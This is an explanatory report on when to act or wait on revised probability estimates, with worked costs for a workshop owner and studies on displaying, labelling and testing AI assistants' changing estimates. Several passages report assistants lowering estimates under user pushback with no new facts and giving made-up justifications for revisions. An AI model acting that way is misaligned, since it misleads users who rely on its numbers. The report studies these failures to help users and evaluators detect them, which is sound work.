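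If the owner has to decide today, they can use the threshold to choose whether to buy a backup. Often, though, the decision can wait. Suppose a later order has a 40% chance of being late. Buying a backup now costs £200, and going without one costs £240 on average. But news arriving tomorrow will change the chance of lateness to either 64% or 16%, with equal probability.

| Tomorrow's estimate | Best choice | Average cost |
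|--|--|--|
| 64% | Buy a backup | £200 |
| 16% | Go without | 0.16 × £600 = £96 |
| Average of the two | | £148 |

Waiting therefore saves £52 compared with buying today. If the owner knew for certain whether the hubs would be late, the average cost would be 0.4 × £200 = £80, so waiting for tomorrow's news achieves a little under half of the possible saving.

The backup may cost more tomorrow. The owner will need it only half of the time, so if tomorrow's price is c, waiting costs c ÷ 2 + £48 on average. That is less than the £200 cost of buying today as long as the price is below £304. The other supplier may also sell out, but even if there is a 50% chance that no backup will be available tomorrow, waiting costs £194 on average, slightly less than buying today.

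News is only worth waiting for if it could change the decision. The owner's original order had a 60% chance of being late. Checking for a courier booking would have changed that to 36% or 84%. Both are above one third, so the owner would have bought the backup either way and had no reason to wait for the check.

### Studies of deciding now or waiting

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, worked out the general rule for two forecasts. Their example is the organiser of a Saturday event, who can cancel cheaply on Thursday, cancel at a higher price on Friday, or go ahead and risk a larger loss if the weather is bad. The organiser should cancel on Thursday only if that costs less than waiting:

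average cost of waiting = P × F + (1 − P) × B × L

P is the chance that Friday's forecast will make the organiser cancel, and F is the fee for cancelling on Friday. B is the chance of bad weather if the organiser goes ahead after seeing Friday's forecast, and L is the loss if that happens. With the workshop owner's numbers, the formula gives 0.5 × £200 + 0.5 × 0.16 × £600 = £148, as before.

Thursday's probability of bad weather isn't enough to calculate P and B. The organiser also needs to know how much the forecast is likely to change by Friday. For temperature forecasts with bell-shaped errors, Jewson and colleagues show that the size of past errors supplies this:

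variance of the revision = variance of the earlier forecast's error − variance of the later forecast's error

This is the same balance as between movement and the reduction in uncertainty. For summer temperatures in Stockholm, the standard deviation of the error was 4.21 degrees for the earlier forecast and 3.79 degrees for the later one, which implies a typical revision of about 1.8 degrees.

The researchers tested their rule on 2,760 summer days in Stockholm between 1989 and 2018, using forecasts made 108 and 36 hours ahead. They counted the hottest 30% of days as bad weather, as if the organiser had to cancel for safety in a heatwave. They compared their rule with three simpler ones: always use the earlier forecast to decide, always wait for the later one, or apply the ordinary threshold to the earlier forecast and again to the later one if the event is still on.

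In 10,000 simulated cases, none of the simpler rules beat the new one. With real forecasts, the new rule was best at most settings, but where late cancellation cost 50% or 60% of the loss, applying the ordinary threshold twice sometimes did better. Jewson and colleagues think this was mostly chance, because the real sample was smaller.

The new rule helped most when cancelling early and waiting were both reasonable options. Always waiting did just as well as the rule when early cancellation was no cheaper than late cancellation, and deciding early did just as well when early cancellation was much cheaper. People in either situation don't need to do the calculation.

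The ordinary threshold gives the wrong answer for mid-range probabilities because it ignores the option of waiting. At a 40% chance of lateness, the workshop owner who follows it would buy a backup today for £200, even though waiting would cost £148 on average.

Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, studied the same mistake in hurricane preparations. A fleet commander in Norfolk, Virginia, for example, has to decide whether to send ships to sea before a storm arrives. The commander can reconsider every six hours but can't undo the preparations once they begin.

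*The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability* (Lederer, 2008) describes the method in detail. Regnier and Harr divided the Atlantic into a grid and used the tracks of 538 storms from 1950 to 2002 to estimate where a storm in each cell would go in the next six hours. They set the cost of preparing in time at 10% of the loss it would prevent, and this cost rose towards the full loss if preparations began late. Working backwards from landfall, they calculated for each position whether it would cost less on average to prepare immediately or wait another six hours.

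This method saved up to 6% of the expected cost in Norfolk and up to 8% in Galveston, Texas, compared with applying the ordinary threshold every six hours. The savings were largest for preparations that take 24 to 60 hours, where waiting 6 to 12 hours often provides valuable information. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about 25%, but slightly more storms hit unprepared targets. The average cost still fell, but a commander responsible for people's lives might not accept the additional unprepared hits.

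These savings may differ for real storms. Regnier and Harr simulated the storms with the same model they used to derive the rule, so the rule was based on exactly the right probabilities of future changes. The model also predicts storm tracks less accurately than the US National Hurricane Center does.

Preparing faster also reduces the losses from waiting. Kim and Bickel point out that investing in quicker evacuations lets officials wait longer and act on better information. Regnier (2020) similarly argues in *What Is Six Hours Worth?* that people who need less time to prepare can decide later, with substantially better forecasts. For the workshop owner, a backup supplier who charges £300 but can deliver at a day's notice is slightly better than one who charges £200 and needs the order today.

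### Decisions that the owner can reverse

So far, buying a backup has been final. If the owner can cancel for a fee, they can also buy now and cancel if tomorrow's news is good. With a £50 fee, this costs £200 if the estimate rises to 64% and £50 + £96 = £146 if it falls to 16%, an average of £173. That's less than a final purchase today (£200) but more than waiting (£148), provided the price stays the same. If the price will rise by more than the fee, buying now with the option to cancel is cheapest.

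The owner should therefore ask which choice would be harder to undo. An owner who doesn't buy a backup today can usually buy one tomorrow, so it makes sense to wait for more information before making a purchase that can't be cancelled. But if the other supplier accepts cancellations and is about to run out of stock, waiting is the choice the owner can't reverse.

### The cost of following noise

This assumes that tomorrow's estimate reflects new information. Suppose instead that the assistant gives 64% or 16% at random, while the true chance of lateness stays at 40%. An owner who trusts the estimate spends £200 on a backup half the time and goes without one the other half, at an average cost of £240. The average across both cases is £220, which is £20 more than ignoring the new estimate and buying the backup.

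| | Average cost |
|--|--|
| Buy today | £200 |
| Wait and follow an informative update | £148 |
| Wait and follow noise | £220 |

The owner also underestimates the costs, expecting to pay £148 on average but paying £220. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* uses the term decision calibration for how well the costs people anticipate match the costs they incur.

In practice, the owner won't know whether a revision is real or noise. When the estimate drops to 16%, going without a backup saves £104 on average if the drop is real and loses £40 on average if it is noise, so it is worthwhile if there is more than a 28% chance that the drop is real. If the true chance of lateness had been 60% before the drop, the average loss from acting on noise would be £160, and the owner would need to be at least 61% sure that the drop was real. The further the previous estimate was from the threshold, the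 surer the owner needs to be that a revision crossing it is real before acting on it.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) makes a similar distinction between farmers. Those who properly combine a forecast with what they already know will benefit if it contains anything new, but those who take it at face value will benefit only if it is better than the information they would otherwise have used. An owner who accepts each new estimate from an assistant is taking it at face value, and a revision made in response to "That sounds high to me" may well be worse than the estimate it replaced.

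### Why users near the threshold change plans most

Noise in the estimate rarely leads to an expensive mistake when the true probability is close to the threshold, because both choices cost about the same. At a 35% chance of lateness, going without a backup costs £210 on average, only £10 more than buying one, so the owner would lose little by making the wrong choice once.

Changing estimates cause the most trouble for users near the threshold, because even small revisions can change their plans. Suppose the true chance of lateness is 35%, the owner has ordered a backup, and the assistant gives five more estimates with random errors of about 4 percentage points. An owner who acts on every estimate will change plans about 2.1 times on average. If each change costs £30 in fees and time, that adds about £64, far more than the £10 at stake in the decision. Someone with a threshold of 50% would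 almost never change plans given the same estimates.

*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) tested how unstable forecasts affect businesses that order stock and can add or cancel units as the forecasts change. Stable forecasts led to higher average profits with every ordering strategy except "procrastination", in which a business waits for the last forecast and ignores the others. Stability made no difference to profits under that strategy because the last forecasts were about equally good whether or not the earlier ones had been stable. An owner who can wait without paying more can ignore changes in the estimate before the deadline, as long as the final estimate is sound.

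### Requiring a margin before changing plans

Many people deal with unsteady estimates by changing their plans only when an estimate crosses the threshold by a clear margin. You can calculate that margin by dividing the cost of switching by the possible loss. If switching costs £30 and the possible loss is £600, the margin should be 30 ÷ 600 = 5 percentage points. An owner with a backup would cancel it only if the chance of lateness fell below 28%, and an owner without one would buy one only if the chance rose above 38%. A slightly wider margin can make sense when more updates are coming, since the owner might have to reverse the change and pay again.

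In the example with a true chance of 35%, the 5-point margin cuts the average number of changes from about 2.1 to 0.3, and their cost from £64 to £9. The margin would also have helped with stream A. When the assistant raised its estimate of on-time delivery to 70%, the 30% chance of lateness would not have been low enough to cancel the backup, so the owner would have kept it throughout.

If the margin is too wide, the owner will miss changes worth making. Suppose a sound final estimate puts the chance of lateness at 24%. Cancelling the backup would cost £30 + £144 = £174, compared with £200 for keeping it. An owner with a 10-point margin would keep the backup and lose £26.

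Margins can also cost time. Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, lists the National Hurricane Center's forecasts for New York before Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Here are the probabilities of tropical-storm-force winds in the 24 hours from 8 am on 29 October:

| Forecast issued at 11 am on | Probability |
|--|--|
| 25 October | 14% |
| 26 October | 31% |
| 27 October | 42% |
| 28 October | 80% |
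| 29 October | 92% |

Someone with a threshold of one third would have started preparing on 27 October. A 10-point margin would have delayed them until 28 October, only 21 hours before the period began. The winds did come. One storm can't show which margin is best, but it shows why a margin is more dangerous for people who need a long time to prepare.

If an assistant's estimates were sound, the earlier ones would add no information to the latest, and the only reason to require a margin before acting on a new estimate would be the effort or expense of changing plans. Noise is a reason for extra caution, but it's better to correct for it directly, for example by averaging several answers, because that removes some of the error instead of only keeping people from acting on it.

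A margin also helps little against pushback. If the assistant had raised its estimate to 75% instead of 70%, the owner would have cancelled the backup despite the 5-point margin. The unsupported drop to 45% would then have led the owner to order it again.

ECMWF's guide suggests that weather forecasters move only part of the way towards a surprising new result. This builds a margin into the forecast and forces the same margin on everyone who uses it. A fleet commander who needs two days to clear a port should have a different margin from a homeowner who can close the shutters in an hour, and they can only choose their own if the forecaster gives them the honest probability.

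### What AI users can't look up

Weather forecasts are updated on a schedule, such as every six hours for the hurricane centre's wind probabilities, and researchers can measure how much the forecasts usually change. Both help people decide whether to act or wait, and Richardson and colleagues published the typical shift in forecast hurricane tracks partly for that purpose. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2025) says that even a simple fact would help. Its made-up example is that a forecast of heavy rain made one day ahead is better than one made five days ahead nine times out of ten.

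An assistant will give a new estimate whenever the owner asks, but the later estimate won't be better informed unless something new has happened or the assistant has found something it missed. The owner also doesn't know how far the assistant's estimates usually move after real news, so P and B in the waiting formula are unknown.

The owner can partly make up for this by waiting for an event instead of another reply. If the supplier has promised to confirm the shipment tomorrow, the owner can ask the assistant today how likely a confirmation is and what the chance of lateness would be with and without one. Suppose its estimates are 60% for a confirmation, 10% for lateness with one, and 70% for lateness without. The owner can use these numbers in the calculation after checking that they are consistent with the assistant's current estimate of lateness. The weighted average is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4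 × 70% = 34%, so if the current estimate is 40%, at least one of the assistant's numbers is wrong.

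## How to show people a revised AI estimate

No published experiment appears to have shown people a series of revised AI probabilities for one claim and measured how they used it. The closest studies test how people respond to a single confidence figure, to hedged wording, or to a chatbot that corrects itself. Others, such as *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which had 240 participants, track people's opinion of an AI as they watch it succeed or fail. These studies help with the design of a display, but advice about showing a whole series still involves some guesswork.

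### How people use an AI's confidence

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered correctly. Each person saw 60 made-up questions with the AI's answers and confidence, and learned after each bet whether the answer was correct. For some participants, the researchers inserted five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence after the tenth question. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged the answers correctly less often (78% against 89%). Inserting five correct answers with low confidence did less damage.

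The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings after the errors |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | $1.18 |

The drop in bets after a single error could have been due to chance, but after several errors bets stayed low for the rest of the session. The loss of trust also spread between topics. Confident mistakes in either maths or trivia lowered bets on the other topic by about half as much as on the same topic.

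Some of this caution was reasonable. Outside the inserted errors, the AI's confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so any answer with more than 55% confidence was right. Someone who worked this out could judge about 91% of the answers correctly, and the control group came close to that. The inserted errors were the first exceptions to this rule. A real assistant can be wrong when it is 85% confident, so one such error should surprise people less.

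People in the game learned the truth within seconds, which seems to matter a lot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant argued for a wrong answer at the end of each session, and participants agreed with it 29% of the time. They took its earlier helpfulness into account only if they had received feedback on their answers. The workshop owner may ask about a delivery and never report back, so the display would need to show the AI's track record.

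Hedged wording can make people more careful. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|--|--|--|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
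| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference. People who saw it were about equally accurate on hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%), so the hedges probably made them warier of the whole system. That wariness helps when the AI is wrong half the time, but might do harm with a more accurate one. People who saw the first-person hedge were also less willing to use the system again.

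Words are a crude way to express a probability. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". If an assistant switched from one phrase to the other between replies, the user might think the estimate had changed when it hadn't. More confident wording also isn't always more persuasive. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that only messages with medium confidence significantly increased how often people switched sides.

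Explanations can raise confidence without helping people judge an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right. Across pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer in about 75% to 78% of pairs. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the correct answer in only 59% to 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

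The gap narrowed when the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People were then better at judging the AI's answers, but their own answers were no more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

### When a chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, come closest to testing a revision. They recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the correction came from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot or from a web page.

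All three corrections changed people's beliefs by about the same amount. On a 7-point scale, people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 when Drew made the correction, 4.79 when the expert did and 4.76 when it came from the web page. Some participants said Drew seemed more honest for correcting itself.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. But every group saw an error, so the experiment shows only that self-correction did less damage than the alternatives. Drew's correction was also right and came with evidence. If people reward the act of correcting, they might also reward an assistant that lowers its estimate from 70% to 45% because a user seemed displeased.

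### The latest number or the whole history

The simplest display shows only the latest estimate. For a sound forecaster this would be enough, because the latest estimate would already contain everything useful in the earlier ones. This display also keeps people from seeing meaningless trends. The University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?* describes Maglio and Polman's finding that a 30% chance feels more likely after a rise from 20% than after a fall from 40%. Pacific Standard's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* describes an experiment at a farmers' market in which a slight upward revision in the chance that an expensive wine was defective led people to choose a much cheaper, lower-quality one.

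AI estimates aren't sound enough for this argument to settle the matter. In stream A (40%, 70%, 45%, 65%), an owner who saw only the final 65% wouldn't know that the estimate had been 45% one message earlier, or that it rose without any new facts. In an ordinary chat the old numbers stay on the screen anyway, so designers can hide them only if they show the estimate in a separate panel or app.

Some indirect evidence supports showing people a history of the estimate. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) showed people a chart of six chatbot traits, such as sycophancy and empathy, calculated from the model's internal activity. In a study of 246 people, those whose chart changed with each message were better at anticipating and judging the chatbot's behaviour than those with a fixed chart. The advantage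 was modest (a Cohen's d of 0.32), and people may interpret a changing probability differently from changing personality traits.

A history can also alarm people for no reason. On election night in November 2016, the *New York Times* showed its live forecast on dials with trembling needles. The forecast updated only every 30 seconds, and most small movements were random, according to Quartz's *Those nerve-wracking New York Times dashboard fluctuations are not all real*. Gregor, one of the designers, explains in *Why we used jittery gauges in our live election forecast* that each needle wandered between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the simulated results to make the uncertainty visible. A reader replied that the needle had kept moving after their ferry lost its phone signal, and that people had mistaken the movement for a trend.

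FlowingData's *needle of uncertainty* (2018) reports that the newspaper turned the jitter off for its 2017 forecasts and let readers switch it off in 2018. Gregor agreed that the dials should have had a note explaining the movement. A chart of stream A would need a note too, because two of its three revisions came without any new facts. A history that marks when evidence arrived would let the owner see this quickly.

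Designers should avoid presenting rising confidence as progress. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded AI forecasters' estimates during their research. On one set of prediction-market questions, their Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability estimates, improved by about 0.03 while their confidence rose by only 1.6 percentage points.

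### Ranges

Showing a range can keep people from taking a number too literally. The Met Office (2023) concluded in a review that most people make better decisions when a weather forecast includes its uncertainty. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing an AI's confidence improved users' performance, although some doubted the figures.

A range around a probability is harder to interpret than a range around a quantity. A snowfall forecast of 4 to 8 inches covers the possible outcomes, but a shipment will either arrive by Friday or not. A "55% to 75%" chance that it arrives could describe how much the assistant's answers vary when someone repeats the question, or where the estimate might be after tomorrow's news. Someone who has to decide today can ignore both, because a 60% chance leads to the same average cost whether the range around it is 10 points wide or 40. The range is more useful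 for deciding whether to wait, but only if it describes how much future news might change the estimate.

Ranges can also be far too narrow. The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast is a weekly estimate of current US economic growth, with bands meant to contain the true figure 50% and 68% of the time. The bank's researchers reconstructed what the current version would have shown during the pandemic. At the end of the second quarter of 2020, the reconstructed estimate was −36.6%, with a 68% band 2.8 points wide. The first official figure was −32.9%, 3.7 points away and outside the band. The next quarter's estimate missed by 8.2 points with a band 2.7 points wide. Few periods are as hard to forecast as 2020, but an AI's range could also be too narrow, since 20 similar answers may share one mistake.

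### The expected size of the next change

A display could show the owner how much the estimate is likely to change. Messori and colleagues point out that researchers have given little attention to explaining forecast changes to non-specialists.

If an estimate p is sound, the typical size of its next revision (the root mean square) is at most √(p × (1 − p)), because its expected movement can't exceed its remaining uncertainty. This limit is 46 percentage points for an estimate of 70% and 22 points for one of 95%. The typical revision is this large only if the next message reveals the outcome, and most messages reveal much less.

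To give a useful figure for the typical size of a revision, the provider would need records of past sequences of estimates, sorted by the kind of message that came before each revision. Weather services have a shortcut, because *Using ensemble forecasts to predict the size of forecast changes* (Jewson and Ziehmann, 2003) showed that the spread of an ensemble predicts the typical size of the next change in its mean. The variation between an assistant's repeated answers probably can't predict the size of its next revision, because it measures noise rather than how much new information will arrive.

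It may be more helpful to show how a particular piece of news would change the estimate. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. It plots past risk as a solid line and expected future risk as a dashed one, with shading for uncertainty. A clinician can select a lab test that nobody has run yet and see how its result could change the prediction. Similarly, the AI might tell the owner that a shipping confirmation would raise the estimate to about 90% and that silence until Thursday would lower it to 30%. The owner would then know what to look out for, and would be less likely to see a trend in this than in a statement that the estimate usually moves by 15 points.

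### What smoothing hides and what it delays

Designers could also make a stream look steadier by moving the displayed figure only halfway towards each new estimate. Here is what this does to stream A:

| | First answer | After the supplier's email | After "That sounds high to me" | After "think again" |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Assistant's estimate | 40% | 70% | 45% | 65% |
| Smoothed figure | 40% | 55% | 50% | 57.5% |

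The Flip-Flop Index falls from 22.5 points to 5. The owner sees a 5-point drop when the assistant had actually lowered its estimate by 25 points under pressure, and so loses the best clue that pressure changes its estimates.

Smoothing also understates the effect of the email, the only real evidence in the conversation. Suppose the email justified 70% and the assistant kept to that figure. The display would show 55%, 62.5%, 66% and then 68%, taking four replies to pass the owner's threshold of about 67% for doing without a backup. A smoothed weather forecast would catch up through scheduled updates, but an AI estimate changes only when someone asks, so an owner who read the email, asked once and left would see only 55%. If a port strike then cut the estimate from 70% to 10%, a display that had reached 70% would at first show 40%.

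Large revisions are sometimes right. One of the forecasters in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* estimated the chance that someone would say "Leprechaun" in an episode of the series *President Curtis*. Its first estimate was 4%, because the word is uncommon. It later raised this to 94% and then 95%, and someone did say the word. Smoothing would have changed the three estimates to 4%, 49% and 72%.

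ECMWF's guide suggests such partial adjustments to weather forecasters, but warns that a forecaster who has smoothed one run will have to catch up if the next moves even further. Smoothing may still be a reasonable compromise for a forecaster who knows the customers. But an assistant's provider usually doesn't know what its users are deciding, and a user who later found out about the smoothing might trust the numbers less.

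Withholding small revisions is a milder option that saves people from worrying about a change from 64% to 66%. But a revision's size is a poor guide to whether it is unfounded. A rule that hid changes of less than 15 points would leave stream A as it was and turn stream B (40%, 50%, 60%, 65%) into 40%, 40%, 60%, 60%. If the rule compares each estimate with the one before it, an estimate could slide from 70% to 40% in six steps of 5 points without the owner seeing any change. Comparing each estimate with the last figure shown avoids this.

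A provider could instead withhold estimates that seem unreliable, but it would also withhold many good ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to discard more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

Averaging estimates based on the same evidence makes more sense than averaging estimates from before and after new evidence arrives. After the supplier's email, the assistant's software could ask several fresh copies of the model the same question, give them all the same facts, and display the average. That figure could change as much as the email justified, then stay the same until another fact arrived. This takes more computation, but it reduces noise without delaying the response to new evidence.

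### "New evidence moved this" and "I was asked again"

The most useful thing a display could add is the kind of message that came before each revision. The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast, which estimates economic growth, shows how this can work. When new data come out, the model compares them with its predictions and multiplies the difference, called "news", by a weight to get the effect on the growth estimate. A chart shows how much each kind of data contributed, and the contributions add up to the week's revision. For example, the New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for 24 May put growth at 1.4%, down 0.4 percentage points, and attributed most of the fall to a disappointing report on durable goods.

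Economists also separate news from other causes. Hayashi and Tachi (2021), in *The nowcast revision analysis extended*, divide each revision into the effects of new observations, corrections to old data and changes in the model's parameters. An assistant's revisions could have similar labels:

| Revision in stream A | Label |
|--|--|
| 40% to 70% | New evidence: the supplier promises to ship on Wednesday |
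| 70% to 45% | Asked again: you expressed doubt but gave no new facts |
| 45% to 65% | Asked again: no new facts |

Revisions that correct a mistake or an oversight, such as forgetting how long the journey takes, need a third label. The label should specify what was wrong or missing so the owner can check it.

Labels would also help when people have reasons for their doubts. After "That sounds high to me", the assistant could keep its estimate and ask whether the owner knows something about the supplier. If the owner replied that two orders had come late this spring, the next revision would be based on evidence.

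You can't always say how much each fact contributed to a revised estimate, because the number of points a fact adds can depend on the order in which the facts arrive. Suppose the estimated chance of on-time delivery starts at 40%. A courier booking then multiplies the odds by 8/3, and a good report from another customer doubles them. Together they raise the estimate to 78%. If the booking comes first, it adds 24 points and the report adds 14. If the report comes first, it adds 17 and the booking adds 21. A display could show the facts in the order they arrived, but it shouldn't present a fact as worth a fixed number of points.

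### When the stated reason isn't the real cause

The New York Fed can calculate why its estimate moved. When a language model gives a reason for a revision, it is generating more text, and that reason may have had nothing to do with the change. For example, an assistant that changed its estimate only because the owner doubted it might explain that suppliers often miss their promised dates, which it could have said before the owner complained. A plausible reason may also lead people to trust the new estimate too much, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence regardless of accuracy.

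Researchers can partly check whether a model's reasoning affects its answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) adds the reasoning steps one at a time and measures the probability of the model's final answer after each. If the reasoning matters, the probability should shift noticeably. If it is high before the first step and stays there, the model had probably settled on the answer first and then justified it.

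The objection is strong against asking a model why it changed its estimate and printing the reply. It is weaker against labels based on the conversation itself, because software can record that a message contained a new email without relying on the model's explanation. A person or another model still has to judge whether a message contains evidence, and messages that mix evidence with other content will cause mistakes. But the owner can check a label such as "no new facts" by reading one line of the conversation.

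The software could also test the cause by removing the email and asking fresh copies of the model. If the estimate goes back to about 40%, the email caused the rise. That doesn't prove the rise was justified, since irrelevant news articles have also raised models' forecasts. The owner still has to judge whether a supplier's promise justifies a 30-point increase.

A display could also include the case against an estimate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares five formats, including one that explains both why the AI's answer might be right and why it might be wrong. For the hubs, "the supplier has promised Wednesday, but has booked no courier yet" would be more useful than three paragraphs supporting 70%.

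### Checks a user can make

Until assistants offer such displays, users can do some of this themselves. The evidence for the four checks below is uneven:

| Check | What supports it | What remains an inference |
|--|--|--|
| Ask without revealing a preferred answer | Experiments in which users' opinions and doubts changed models' answers | That neutral wording improves probabilities as much as it improves answers |
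| Ask several times and compare | Measurements of random variation, and the arithmetic of averaging | That the average is close to the truth, since all the answers may share an error |
| Restate all the evidence in a fresh conversation | Experiments in which models stuck to earlier answers they could see | That the new estimate is more accurate than the old one |
| Ask which fact caused the change | Little direct evidence | That a missing or old fact points to an unfounded revision |

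The evidence best supports neutral wording, so "How likely are the hubs to arrive by Friday?" is better than "They won't make it by Friday, will they?" The owner should leave out opinions but still include useful facts. For example, instead of "I don't trust this supplier", the owner can write "This supplier delivered two of its last ten orders late", which the assistant can weigh.

A fresh conversation leaves out the owner's objections and the assistant's earlier estimates, unless the owner pastes them in. The owner should include the facts on both sides. Even then, a different number doesn't prove that the first one was wrong, as the summaries in the secret-city experiment showed. If the two estimates differ widely, the owner can look for a fact that appears in only one conversation.

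An owner who asks which fact changed the estimate should treat the reply as something to check. If the assistant names the email, the owner can reread it. If it names information it already had when it gave the previous estimate, it may have caught an oversight or may have made up a justification, so the owner has to judge the argument on its merits.

The checks work better together. The owner could ask for the estimate in ten new conversations, describing the order neutrally each time and including the supplier's email in only five. If the answers average 66% with the email and 41% without it, and vary by only a few points within each group, the email does change the estimate, and the 45% in stream A was probably a reaction to the owner's doubt.

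## How to test a stream of AI estimates

A user can check one conversation, but an evaluator who wants to know whether an assistant's revisions are generally sound needs many conversations and control over every message in them. The methods already exist in separate experiments, and an evaluator could combine them like this:

1. Choose claims with outcomes that are known, or soon will be, but that the model can't have learned in training.
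2. Write a conversation about each claim, save it at a fixed point and continue it in several different ways.
3. Run each continuation more than once to measure random variation.
4. After every message, record the estimate for the same claim.
5. Score the streams on several measures, alongside simple rivals such as an estimate that never changes.

### Choosing the claims

Old prediction markets are a good source of claims. *Hindcast* (2026) takes questions that Polymarket has resolved and has models forecast them as of an earlier date, using only Reddit posts from before then. An evaluator can move the date forward over the period a market was open to see how calibration changes as evidence builds up. Access to the posts improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, by up to 23%. But it made forecasts about entertainment worse, because the models treated hype as evidence. An evaluator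 should report results by topic as well as overall.

Real events show whether a claim came true, but not what the right probability was halfway through the conversation. Artificial problems do. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed models the flips of a biased coin one at a time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct chance of heads on the next flip is

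(1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far)

Suppose a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at the start. After three heads in four flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. An evaluator can compare every AI estimate with the correct figure instead of waiting for an outcome. No such formula exists for evidence like a supplier's email, so a good test needs both claims with a calculable probability and claims without one.

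Some errors can be found without a formula and before the outcome is known. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that an evaluator can check at once whether forecasts are consistent with each other. If an assistant gives a 70% chance that the hubs arrive by Friday and a 40% chance that they don't, at least one figure is wrong. At those prices, two bets that each pay £1 if they win, one on each outcome, would cost £1.10 together and return exactly £1.

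### Writing the messages

Suppose the assistant has just put on-time delivery at 70%. The evaluator saves the conversation and continues it in five ways, each ending with the same question about Friday:

| Next message | Example | What a sound estimate does |
|--|--|--|
| Question only | "How likely are the hubs to arrive by Friday?" | Stays near 70% |
| Placebo | "The hubs are for touring bikes." | Stays near 70% |
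| Pushback | "That sounds high to me." | Stays near 70%, unless the user is known to judge suppliers well |
| Informative | A receipt showing that the courier has collected the hubs | Rises |
| Misleading | An anonymous post claiming that the supplier has closed, although it emailed this morning | Falls slightly, if at all |

The first continuation provides the baseline, like the control conversations in Huang and Zhang's study of pushback.

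It can be hard to write a placebo that has no bearing on the claim. One example that Zhang, Yang and colleagues give for their guessing games is "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes", which a model could reasonably take as a reason to trust the earlier clues. It is safer to use several different placebos and ask people who don't know the purpose of the test whether each one bears on the claim.

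Tests of misleading messages also need a neutral message as a placebo. Lu and Zhang planted AI-written fake news articles among the evidence that small models used for forecasting. Adding any article tended to raise these models' estimates, so a rise after a fake one didn't show that its claims had any effect. If a fake article raised an estimate by 12 points and a neutral one raised it by 5, the fake article's claims would account for only 7 points.

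Fixed scripts make models easy to compare, because every model reads the same words. But they leave out the model's own replies, which can affect its later estimates. Samanta and colleagues compared models that only read the evidence with models that also talked to a simulated user. In disputes from a Reddit forum, the models that talked to the user favoured the user more. In a medical task, they also got worse at judging how urgent a patient's symptoms were. An evaluator should therefore run some conversations live.

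### Recording one claim at every turn

Asking for an estimate can change the next one, because the earlier number becomes part of the model's input. To avoid this, the evaluator can ask for each estimate in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. Ordinary users leave the numbers in, so it is worth testing both ways. The difference between the two sets of estimates shows how much the model's earlier numbers anchor its later ones.

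The form of the question also matters, because models choosing between lettered options may favour a particular letter. Samanta and colleagues asked each question several times, with each answer appearing in every position, and averaged the results. For a yes-or-no claim, this means asking twice, with the options swapped the second time.

If the assistant's answer changes, for example from Thursday to Monday, its two confidence figures don't form a stream. The evaluator can recover one by asking for the probability of every possible day, both times:

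| | Thursday | Friday | Monday | Later | By Friday |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| First reply | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
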